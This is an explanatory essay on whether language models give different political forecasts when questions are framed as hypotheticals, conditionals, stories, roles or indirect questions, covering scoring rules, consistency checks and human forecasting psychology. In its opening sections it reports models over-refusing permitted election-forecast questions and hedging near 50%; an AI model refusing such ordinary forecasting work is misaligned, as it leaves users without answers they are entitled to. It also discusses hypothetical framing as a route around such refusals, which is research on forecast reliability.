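# Do Language Models Forecast Political Events Differently When the Question Is Framed as Hypothetical?

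## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can make forecasts. Asked about a future election, court ruling or ceasefire, a model can give a probability, which researchers can score once the outcome is known. But developers have reasons to keep their models out of electoral controversy, and a model that declines a direct question about an election may answer when the user frames it as a hypothetical, a story or a role to play. It is unclear whether such an answer is a forecast that training had suppressed, a distortion introduced by the fictional framing, or the number the model would have given anyway.

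Take a question that stayed open until 3 November 2026: will the Democratic Party win control of the US Senate? Before the vote, the crowd of human forecasters behind Metaculus' *2026 US Midterm Elections* put the chance at 72.1%. Democrats won, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). Someone who wanted a language model's forecast that October could have typed any of these:

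- Direct question: "How likely is it that Democrats will win control of the Senate in November?"
- Hypothetical label: "Hypothetically, how likely is it that Democrats will win control of the Senate in November?"
- Conditional question: "If Democrats win the House, how likely is it that they also win the Senate?"
- Narrative prompt: "Write a scene set on 5 November 2026 in which a newsreader announces which party won the Senate."
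- Indirect question: "What share of Ohio voters will tell exit pollsters that they chose the Democrat for Senate?"

Adding the word "hypothetically" to a direct question does not change what the question asks or the facts it provides, so a model with a settled estimate should give the same number for both versions.

The conditional question has a different right answer from the unconditional one. The Metaculus crowd gave 72.0% to Democrats winning both chambers, 23.7% to a Democratic House with a Republican Senate, 0.1% to a Republican House with a Democratic Senate, and 4.1% to Republicans winning both. The overall chance of a Democratic Senate was therefore about 72%. Given a Democratic House, it was 72.0 / (72.0 + 23.7), or about 75%, and given a Republican House, it was 0.1 / (0.1 + 4.1), or about 2%. The same forecasters can hold all three views without contradicting themselves. Conditional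 questions are also harder to score, since they count only if the condition comes true. Democrats did take the House as well, as Miller (2026) reported in *Balance of power latest*, so the question that assumed a Democratic House counts.

A narrative prompt asks for a story rather than a forecast, and a story need not follow the odds. A writer who thinks the Democrats will probably win may still prefer to write an upset. A single story also gives an outcome, while the direct question asks for a probability. A researcher can request a hundred stories and count the Democratic wins, but the count may not match the model's estimate. A model that puts the chance of a Democratic win at 72% will produce about 72 wins if it varies its endings in line with the odds, but 100 if it always writes the most likely ending. A role prompt asks the model to answer as a named person or type of person, so its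 answer may also differ from the model's own forecast. If a veteran Republican pollster would have said 45%, then 45% is a good portrayal, whatever the model's own answer would be.

The indirect question asks about something related to the event, without supposition or fiction, and leaves the reader to infer the forecast. The answer can leave much of that forecast undetermined. For example, Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to win control of the Senate, so even a perfect guess at Ohio's exit poll would have settled only one race.

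### How a model arrives at a number

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The model therefore produces a reply of "72%" the same way it produces any other text. The baseline prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) simply asks for "a probabilistic estimate expressed between 0% and 100%" and then gives the question. Other prompts have the model reason before it answers. The one in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) has it restate the question, list and rate reasons for no and for yes, weigh them, write down an initial probability, check that for over- or underconfidence, and then give its final probability.

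Researchers can also compute a model's confidence from its token probabilities instead of using the probability it states. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) did this with small, older models. The two figures may differ, so a stated probability is only indirect evidence of what the model has computed.

A model's forecast depends heavily on what it has read. In an informal test two weeks before the midterms, Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, found that all ten chatbots predicted a Democratic Senate after consulting polls and betting markets, but six predicted a Republican one without them. A comparison of two wordings therefore means little unless it keeps the information fixed and allows for random variation between runs. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, ran one forecasting agent (a model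 that searches and reads documents before answering) eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 38% of the questions, its answers fell on both sides of 50%, even though nothing changed between runs. The "framing gap" is the difference between a model's answers to the same question in two wordings, beyond this ordinary variation.

A model may decline to answer because of how it was trained or deployed. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers train it further towards replies that human or automated raters prefer and that fit the company's rules. They can also add standing instructions or a separate filter that intercepts certain topics. A rule meant to stop a model from taking sides can easily block forecasts too, although "the Democrats will probably win" is not an endorsement. In one refusal quoted in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), from the older model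 Claude 3 Haiku, the stated reason was to "avoid making partisan predictions or influencing political outcomes". The question concerned Kamala Harris, and the same model did answer for Donald Trump. The stated reason is itself generated text, so it is weak evidence of the actual cause. Wording can also greatly affect how often a model declines. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini declined 98% of brief versions of Swiss ballot questions in German, but 13% of versions with full context. Those questions ask for a political stance, not a forecast.

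Hedging is harder to detect than refusal, which here includes sending the user to other sources. A model can give a forecast but commit to very little by staying near 50%. With the baseline prompt, the forecasts from the models that Schoenegger and colleagues tested were on average 13.4 percentage points away from 50%. Some of that closeness to 50% surely reflects real uncertainty, but a single answer can't show how much.

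### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability for question i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasting 0.5 on every question scores 0.25.

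The score rewards forecasters for reporting what they actually think. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and this is smallest when q equals p. Suppose the Senate really was a 72% proposition. Stating 0.72 then gives an expected score of about 0.20. Stating 0.95 gives about 0.255, slightly worse than shrugging and answering 50%, even though 0.95 is on the right side. On the night itself the bold forecast looked better: 0.95 scored 0.0025 and the crowd's 72.1% scored 0.078. One election can't separate insight from bravado, which is why accuracy claims need many questions.

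Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them occur. A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups forecasts into bins by probability and averages the gap between each bin's average forecast and the share of its events that happened, weighted by bin size. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 events an 80% chance and 42 of them (70%) happen, and gives another 40 events a 30% chance and 12 of them (30%) happen. The gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

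A good forecaster needs refinement as well as calibration. Refinement is the ability to tell likelier events from less likely ones. Liptay and colleagues give the example of a meteorologist who never looks at a radar and forecasts London's average chance of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella. Among the four agents they compared, the one running on Grok 4.20 had the best calibration but the worst Brier score (0.165), while the one running on Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score (0.131) because its refinement was better. So a wording that improves a model's calibration may only have pushed its answers towards the average.

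### More answers, different answers, better answers

Rewording a question can reduce refusals, change the forecasts, and make them more accurate. These effects don't always occur together, and a lot of confusion about hypothetical prompts comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, a model might stop refusing but give the same forecasts as before, or its forecasts might rise on some questions and fall on others without changing overall accuracy.

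Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 political questions when a user asks directly and 95 when the user asks for a story. The average Brier scores for the two sets can't be fairly compared, because the extra 35 questions may be harder or easier than the other 60. A fair comparison uses only the 60 questions that the model answered both ways. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* raises a related concern that the models that supply percentages may be an unrepresentative group, more likely than the rest to give confident numbers.

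Of the three, accuracy takes the most questions to establish. Liptay and colleagues needed 1,417 questions to detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score. A dozen Senate races would be far too few, especially because races in the same year tend to swing toward the same party.

People usually hope a hypothetical prompt will make a model more candid. We have no record of a model's private beliefs to check its answers against, so candour needs a testable definition. An answer is more candid if it is closer to the model's other answers on the same matter (in paraphrases, repeated runs and related questions) and closer to outcomes over many questions. Suppose the direct question yields 50%, the model's state-by-state forecasts imply about 70%, and a story prompt yields 95%. The 70% figure is more likely to reflect what the model's information supports, even though 95% is the boldest forecast. The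 test needs the comparison with outcomes because a model can be consistently wrong, and agreement among its answers would then show only that the error is stable. It needs the comparison with other answers because a wording can improve accuracy by adding something, such as a reminder to look up how often similar events have happened, without revealing anything that was already there.

There is some evidence that a forecast's distance from 50% is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the main experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, which tested 38 prompts, the two that produced the forecasts farthest from 50% were also the only two that changed accuracy significantly. Both made it worse, by about 0.03 in Brier score. A step-by-step reasoning prompt produced forecasts almost as far from 50% that were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the baseline. The models were from 2024, so the effects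 may differ in size for newer ones, but the experiment gives no reason to treat a forecast farther from 50% as more candid.

### How well models forecast at the end of 2026

A suppressed forecast is worth extracting only if the model forecasts well, and the best systems now do. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy. A year earlier, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that frontier models were still well behind them. The institute acknowledges that its parity result is weakened because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates statistically from those.

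The newest result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, which compares people and bots on the same questions. Ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot.

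Most of these are specialised systems with search tools and several models working together. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general chatbots are about six months behind. He also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts would not guess, he adds, whether models now beat the average smart person on conditional questions. The test result is a reason to expect some loss of accuracy, at least for this kind of hypothetical framing.

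In 2025, de Neufville wrote that models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, which may influence his view, though he did change his mind in public. When human experts reviewed the worst forecasts from Liptay and colleagues' Opus agent, they found that its main errors of strategic judgement were in reading leaders' incentives and guessing whether they would follow through. For example, it gave a 72% chance to a long strike at Nigerian universities, largely because a union president had promised one, but the union settled.

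Strong systems also answer charged questions that aren't framed as fiction. For Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), three AI forecasters gave probabilities of 26%, 37% and 42% that two or more losing candidates for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the midterms, while the human crowd gave 17%. Some chatbots decline such questions, but not because language models in general are unable to answer them.

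No published study appears to put the same political questions to models both directly and hypothetically, count the refusals, and score the answers against outcomes. Schoenegger and colleagues used a similar method, recording refusals and scoring every prompt wording, but their 100 questions covered weather and interest rates as well as elections. Their prompts included a superforecaster persona and one named "Hypothetical Scenario Analysis", and neither changed accuracy significantly. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* covers politics and reports refusals but uses only indirect questions, while Bright Line Watch asks about contested political topics only directly. Any answer has to combine evidence from partial designs like these.

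## What probability theory requires when a question is reworded

To tell whether a hypothetical framing has distorted a forecast, we need to know what a careful forecaster would answer under each framing. For some framings, we can work this out from probability theory. It assigns probabilities to events regardless of wording, so two questions about the same event that supply the same information must get the same answer. Statisticians call a set of probabilities coherent if it obeys the rules of probability theory.

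Take an election between candidate A and one rival, and a law that A supports. A forecaster gives A a 55% chance of winning, and gives the law a 30% chance of passing if A wins and a 10% chance if A loses. The law's overall chance is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

P(law passes) = 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.165 + 0.045 = 0.21

The question "How likely is the law to pass?" should therefore get 21%, with or without a hypothetical label, while "Suppose A wins. How likely is the law to pass?" should get 30%. If a model's answer rises from 21% to 30% because of the word "hypothetically", the model has made a mistake. The same rise is correct when the user tells the model to suppose that A wins, and it does not reveal a hidden forecast.

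*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten automatic checks based on such rules. Five of them matter most for reworded questions. F(P) is the model's forecast for event P.

| Check | Rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q are the same event | 0.21 with or without "hypothetically" |
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | The law fails: 0.79 |
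| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | The law passes by a two-thirds majority: at most 0.21 |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | A wins and the law passes: 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.165 |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | The sum that gives 0.21 |

The paraphrase check applies to hypothetical labels, and the last two checks apply to conditional questions. No check applies to narrative or role prompts, because neither is a question about how likely the event is.

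### Measuring a violation

Models' answers vary a little from run to run, so a useful test must measure how badly a set of forecasts breaks a rule. Paleka and colleagues do this by treating the forecasts as prices. Suppose a model answers 0.21 to the direct question and 0.30 to the one with the label. A trader could buy a ticket for 21 cents that pays a dollar if the law passes, sell an identical ticket for 30 cents, and keep nine cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book.

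If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat this forever and make an unlimited profit from even the smallest inconsistency. The measure therefore uses a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves a price from p₀ to p earns ln(p/p₀) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative.

The trader's best plan here is to move both prices to the same value, about 0.2524. If the law passes, the trader gains 0.184 on the first price and loses 0.173 on the second, a profit of 0.011. If it fails, the trader loses 0.055 on the first and gains 0.066 on the second, again a profit of 0.011. Any other common price would earn less in one of the two cases, so 0.011 is the most that the trader can guarantee, and that is the violation score. For two wordings with answers a and b, the general formula is

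V = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

The score is zero when the answers agree. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the score is 0.01 or higher, which is roughly the score for giving one party a 50% chance of winning the presidency and the other 60%. Answers of 21% and 30% just fail. Answers of 1% and 10% are also nine points apart but score about 0.05, because one is ten times the other. The threshold is a convention, not an estimate of how much answers vary between runs, so a failed check alone doesn't establish a framing gap.

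### What consistency tests have found

Models often failed these checks in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 56% of the paraphrase checks and 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites. Forecasters with fewer violations also tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation varied by check. Violations of the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the paraphrase check, which covers hypothetical labels, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.13, making it a fairly weak guide to accuracy. The study compared only a small set of forecasters, and better models may be both more consistent and more accurate.

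In newer tests, the consistency of a model's forecasts depended heavily on whether it could see its other answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of related questions, many of them political. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". Almost every model broke almost every probability rule in more than half of the cases when the chats were separate. When the questions came in a single chat, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 failed only one of the 30 sets. A test of hypothetical framing that asks both versions in the same conversation will probably miss most of the gap between the answers.

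Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest difference as a failure, so ordinary variation probably accounts for some of the failures. True paraphrases are also hard to write. For example, one question in a pair is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the other is whether courts will "strike down" those restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so the answers could reasonably differ, but blocking should then be more likely. Gemini instead gave blocking a 30% probability and striking down 35%.

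*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separated variation from lasting inconsistency in seven recent models. Potash gave them short sets of invented records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources reporting that a factory would close. He then asked for the overall probability of an event and, in separate calls, for the component probabilities needed to calculate it, as 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10 give 0.21 above. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were on average within 2 percentage points of the figures calculated from their component probabilities.

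He also asked some of the questions in three wordings, including "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy. Most of GLM's discrepancies appeared in some wordings but not others, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while many of Gemini's persisted in every wording. The best current models can keep such probabilities consistent when the prompt contains all the evidence. A real election forecast also draws on whatever the model remembers or looks up, so the wording could affect it more.

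### "If A wins" and "if A had won"

The rule for conditional questions applies when the forecaster supposes that something will turn out to be true, but not when the forecaster supposes, contrary to fact, that something had been true. These two kinds of question can have very different answers.

Suppose the national mood affects both A's race and the legislature. A's party takes the legislature in 80% of the cases where A wins and in 20% of those where A loses. With A in office, the law has a 35% chance in a friendly legislature and a 10% chance in a hostile one. Before the election, the answer to "If A wins, will the law pass?" is

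0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30

Now suppose A has lost, and someone who hasn't yet seen the results for the legislature asks, "If A had won, would the law have passed?" A's defeat is a sign that A's party probably lost the legislature too. Imagining a different result in A's race alone leaves that other result as it was, so the answer is

0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.15

The question can also suppose that someone imposes the outcome. If a court installed A regardless of the vote, A's arrival in office would be no evidence about the legislature. The chance that A's party takes the legislature would stay at its pre-election 53% (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2), which gives the law about a 23% chance. A user who types "hypothetically, if A were president" could mean any of these versions, so a model that answers 30%, 23% or 15% may be correct.

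In Potash's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each once answered a question about an imposed condition with the rate for cases where the condition had merely occurred. DeepSeek answered 67% when the correct answer was 60.5%. The questions used a small table of numbers, and the models otherwise answered them almost perfectly.

Forecasts of what would have happened can't be scored against real outcomes, because the events they describe never took place. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used simulated worlds instead. They paused a strategy game, ran it forward 1,000 times from the same point and counted how often each event followed. They then told 24 models one true fact about what came next and asked the same question again. Where the fact should have changed the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models changed it in the right direction 86% to 94%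 of the time. But the size of the changes was so far off that, across all the questions, the new forecasts were on average no more accurate than the old ones. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and would perhaps do better with more. Still, a strange answer to "suppose A wins" may only mean that the model is bad at judging how much A's victory should change the forecast.

### Why a story is not a paraphrase

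Something can be true in a story without being likely. In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) explained truth in a story using possible worlds, the complete ways that things might have been. He considered the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact and, from these, selected those that differ least from our own. Whatever is true in all the selected worlds is true in the fiction.

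In a novel where Republicans kept the Senate in November 2026, the author doesn't need to mention that the Senate has 100 members, because that carries over from our world. The Republican win is true in the novel because the author wrote it, whether its chance in our world was 28% or 1%. Lewis also offers a second version, which uses the world as the story's original community believed it to be, so even the background details may reflect common belief rather than fact.

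The chapter *Fictional truth* defends a related rule against a series of counterexamples: something is true in a story if it would have been true had the story's explicit facts been true. This is the "if A had won" kind of supposition, with the writer choosing the condition. Philosophers disagree about how much such rules determine. Blumberg and Holguín (2023), in *Fictional Reality*, hold that every meaningful question about a fiction has an answer, including how many hairs Sherlock Holmes has on his head. None of these theories implies that a story's plot indicates how likely events are.

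We could learn more from the details that a model fills in for itself. Suppose the user asks for a scene set after the law has passed and doesn't name the president. In the example, A won in 0.165/0.21, or about 79%, of the cases where the law passes. A model that filled in such details in line with its forecasts would name A in about 79 scenes out of 100. This would be a conditional forecast, and it would not show how likely the law is to pass.

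A model may not fill in details this way, because stories and news reports favour events worth telling and rarely describe a bill that dies quietly in committee. Paleka and colleagues had a similar problem when they generated forecasting questions from news articles. Most of the questions would have resolved "yes" if left unchanged, since articles mostly describe things that happened, so the researchers had a model swap names and other key details to get a better balance.

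Stories also need detail, and every added detail makes the whole story less likely. The law has a 21% chance of passing, which includes a 16.5% chance of passing under A. If one in ten of those wins under A is by a single vote, the chance that the law passes under A by one vote is under 2%. Readers may still find the most detailed version the most believable, which is the conjunction error that psychologists have documented in people.

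### When the choice of question is evidence

One could object that every question carries some information, because people don't pick scenarios at random. Someone who asks about A resigning over a scandal may have heard something, so a forecaster could reasonably give a resignation a higher probability. The questions drawn from news articles show that this effect can be large.

But the choice of topic gives the same hint when the question is direct, so a gap between the two wordings is justified only if the wording itself carries information. Raising the law's probability from 0.21 to 0.30 multiplies its odds by 1.6. The word "hypothetically" would justify that only if people used it 1.6 times as often about laws that later pass as about laws that later fail. It seems more likely that people use the word for things they don't expect. If a researcher chooses the wording by coin toss and tells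 the model so, the wording carries no information.

Even where a framing carries information, the forecasts made under it should still be consistent with each other. If the label raises the chance that the law passes to 30%, it must lower the chance of failure to 70%. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) make this point in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, where they asked GPT-OSS-120B about stock returns and added short notes from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." An optimistic remark about a company might justify changing a forecast, but it can't justify forecasts that contradict each other. Most of the notes made the model's probabilities significantly less coherent, some by a factor of ten. When they repeated questions without notes, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, so random variation explains little of the incoherence.

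### Coherent and wrong

A coherent model can still be badly wrong. Suppose a model gives A a 90% chance of winning, and gives the law a 60% chance if A wins and a 20% chance if A loses. To be coherent, its overall forecast for the law must be 56%. The model could give that answer under every label and paraphrase, and pass every check in the table. But if the true chance is 21%, its expected Brier score is worse than that of a forecaster who says 21% by (0.56 − 0.21)², or about 0.12. A model that answers 50% to everything also passes the paraphrase, negation and expected evidence checks.

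FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, replies that this rarely happens with good models. It argues that individually reasonable forecasts can be consistent and wrong only if they all err in a coordinated direction, and it reports that its more consistent agents forecast better. Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern across 15 models, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. However, incoherence differed about a hundredfold between the most and least coherent models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

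Errors in political forecasts are often correlated. If polls miss the same kind of voter everywhere, forecasts for thirty Senate races can all be wrong in the same direction and still be consistent with one another. Out-of-date information can have the same effect. In Wheeler's test, six chatbots predicted a Republican Senate when they couldn't look anything up, and each may still have been coherent.

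Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to remove contradictions, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use an example to explain why removing contradictions may not help. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which can't both be right. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction, and brings both forecasts closer to the truth if the true chances are 50% and 40%. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the change makes it less accurate.

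On real questions, a language model not trained for the task reconciled GPT-5.1's forecasts and removed every measured contradiction, but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model that Yuan and colleagues trained for the task removed most of the contradictions and improved the score by 9.3%. When the model had no access to the reasoning behind each forecast, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore depended on weighing the evidence behind the conflicting answers.

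The same problem arises when a model's direct and hypothetical answers disagree. In Potash's tests, the estimate a model built from separate suppositions was closer to the truth than its direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time. Those tests gave models no political reason to hold back, so they don't show whether a hypothetical framing draws more candid answers about politics.

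## How imagined scenarios change people's political forecasts

Psychologists have tested how imagining an outcome affects people's predictions of it. Before the 1976 US presidential election between Jimmy Carter and President Gerald Ford, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Carter or Ford winning. Students who imagined a Carter victory then rated Carter's chances higher than students who imagined a Ford victory did.

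Earlier researchers had thought that such effects came from explaining an event, because an explanation supplies reasons why it might happen. Carroll had some of the students also explain the result they imagined, and their forecasts didn't differ from those of students who only imagined it. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily. But the effect was inconsistent. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major post-season game, but they didn't predict a better season record.

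Carter won, so imagining his victory happened to move students' forecasts in the right direction. But the experimenter chose which victory each student imagined, and an arbitrary shift makes forecasts worse on average. Suppose the right forecast for Carter is 50%, and imagining a candidate's victory adds 10 percentage points to that candidate's chances. The half of the students who imagine Carter winning then give him 60%, and the half who imagine his opponent winning give him 40%. Each group's expected Brier score is worse by 0.1² = 0.01.

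*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) lists five other studies in which imagining or explaining an outcome made it seem more likely. Homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it, which suggests that participants weren't only giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted, though the exercise may have made them want cable more. Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. Imagining a victory for an obscure third-party candidate could therefore make it seem even more remote.

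Taking another voter's point of view is closer to a role prompt. In research on the 2016 US presidential election, a short exercise of this kind weakened people's tendency to predict a win for the candidate they preferred. A repeat on the day before the 2020 election found no such effect. The 329 participants were Americans with a preferred candidate, and all could earn a $1 bonus for naming the winner. Some first imagined the world from the viewpoint of a person with the opposite preference, and some also predicted that person's forecast. Most expected a supporter of the other candidate to predict that candidate's win (93% of Biden's supporters and 74% of Trump's). Yet their own forecasts were about as partisan as those of people who did not do the exercise. The experimenters could rule out an effect even a third as large as the original.

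### Why a more detailed scenario can seem likelier

Carroll's students imagined the outcome they were about to predict. A scenario can also add a cause for the outcome, which can mislead even professionals. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance of "a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year.

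The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very large answers.) The two figures can't both be right, because a break that comes with an invasion also counts as a break. Psychologists call it the conjunction error when people rate two events together as more likely than one of them. Students made the same mistake about natural disasters. They gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

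Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely it is that both will happen. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance of happening and, if it happened, would have a 30% chance of causing a break in diplomatic relations. The chance of both is 0.3%, but a forecaster who starts from the 30% may not lower the estimate enough. Another of their results supports the idea that the link between the events matters. Of 115 students asked about a randomly chosen man, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the age described a second, unrelated man, only 29% made this error.

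No forecaster in the Istanbul experiment saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Perhaps those asked only about the break never thought of Poland, and the scenario usefully reminded the others of it. In that case, the lower figure was the worse forecast. The experiment shows that at least one average was wrong, but not which one. A reminder can't explain the heart attack result, because those students saw both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of assigning probabilities.

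Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's broader criticism that many such errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies rather than the probability of a single event. Tversky and Kahneman had already reduced the conjunction error by changing how they asked the question, but asking for percentages did not eliminate it. When they asked 147 students what percentage of surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the narrower group.

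Real stakes didn't remove the error either. In another experiment, people chose which sequence of die rolls to bet on. One option was the same as a shorter option but with an extra roll added at the start, so it could appear only if the shorter one did. Even so, 62% of people making a hypothetical bet chose the longer sequence, and the error persisted among people playing for substantial sums. For this problem at least, the content of the options mattered far more than whether the bet was hypothetical.

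### Splitting a forecast into simpler questions

An indirect question can avoid scenarios. In *Partisan bias, attribute substitution, and the benefits of an indirect format*, Comerford and Soll (2025) surveyed 518 Americans in April 2012, when Barack Obama was president and the economy was recovering from a deep recession. They asked some directly whether the country's financial situation would get better or worse over the next year. Others rated how good times were and how good they would be a year later, and the researchers inferred a forecast from the difference.

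They scored each forecast as −1 for worse, 0 for the same and 1 for better. The averages for the 312 Republicans and Democrats in the sample were:

| | Direct question | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | −0.44 | 0.49 |
| Democrats | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Gap | 0.85 | 0.16 |

Most of the partisan gap disappeared because Republicans became much more optimistic. The optimistic forecast was also correct, at least by the unemployment rate, which fell from 8.2% to 7.5% over the following year. A later survey in 2012 used different wording and again found a smaller partisan gap with the indirect questions.

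Comerford and Soll attribute the difference to attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Someone who wonders whether the economy will improve may answer according to how they feel about it now. If that feeling lowers a person's ratings of both years by the same amount, b, subtraction removes it:

(next year − b) − (this year − b) = next year − this year

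A bias that affects only the rating of next year would remain.

The two formats might also give different results because partisans use the direct question to cheer for their own side, which is harder to do across two separate ratings. Comerford and Soll reject this explanation. Democrats could have used the direct question to praise Obama, yet they were less optimistic when asked directly than when asked indirectly. This is good evidence that cheering wasn't the whole cause, but it may have contributed. The direct question lowered the Democrats' average by 0.24 and the Republicans' by 0.93. If 0.24 of the Republican drop came from the same gloom that affected Democrats, the other 0.69 could come from Republicans' lower opinion of the economy, some deliberate criticism of Obama, or both.

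The indirect format also improved accuracy when people estimated past changes in politicians' poll ratings. For Donald Trump's approval rating, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 18 percentage points with the direct question and 10 with the indirect one. For Joe Biden's favourability, the errors were 28 and 16 points. Asked directly, Democrats thought on average that Biden's rating had risen by 19 points in three months, when it had fallen by three points. Comerford and Soll caution that they could check accuracy on only five outcomes. Their method also suits questions about change rather than questions such as "Who will win the Senate?", which can't be divided into a rating for today and a rating for next year.

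### Telling belief from partisan display

Paying people for correct answers tests more directly whether they mean what they say, because giving an answer they don't believe to support their party then costs them money. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) did this in national surveys in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president, with questions about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were wrong in the direction that suited their party and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Offering $1 or $2 for each correct answer reduced the bias to 6.1 points.

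In 2008 the researchers also tried an unpaid appeal, asking people to answer "as accurately as you can". Bias was 9.9 points without encouragement, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the appeal. Mentioning Bush in the questions appeared to increase the bias and to halve the benefit of encouraging accuracy, although the halving was not statistically significant.

Payment probably brought out beliefs that some people had been hiding, since encouragement made little difference to people who knew little about politics and worked best on those who knew a lot. But it may also have led people to answers they didn't already have in mind. Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and assumes that it must be high under a Republican president. A reason to be accurate may lead her to think harder and reach a better answer.

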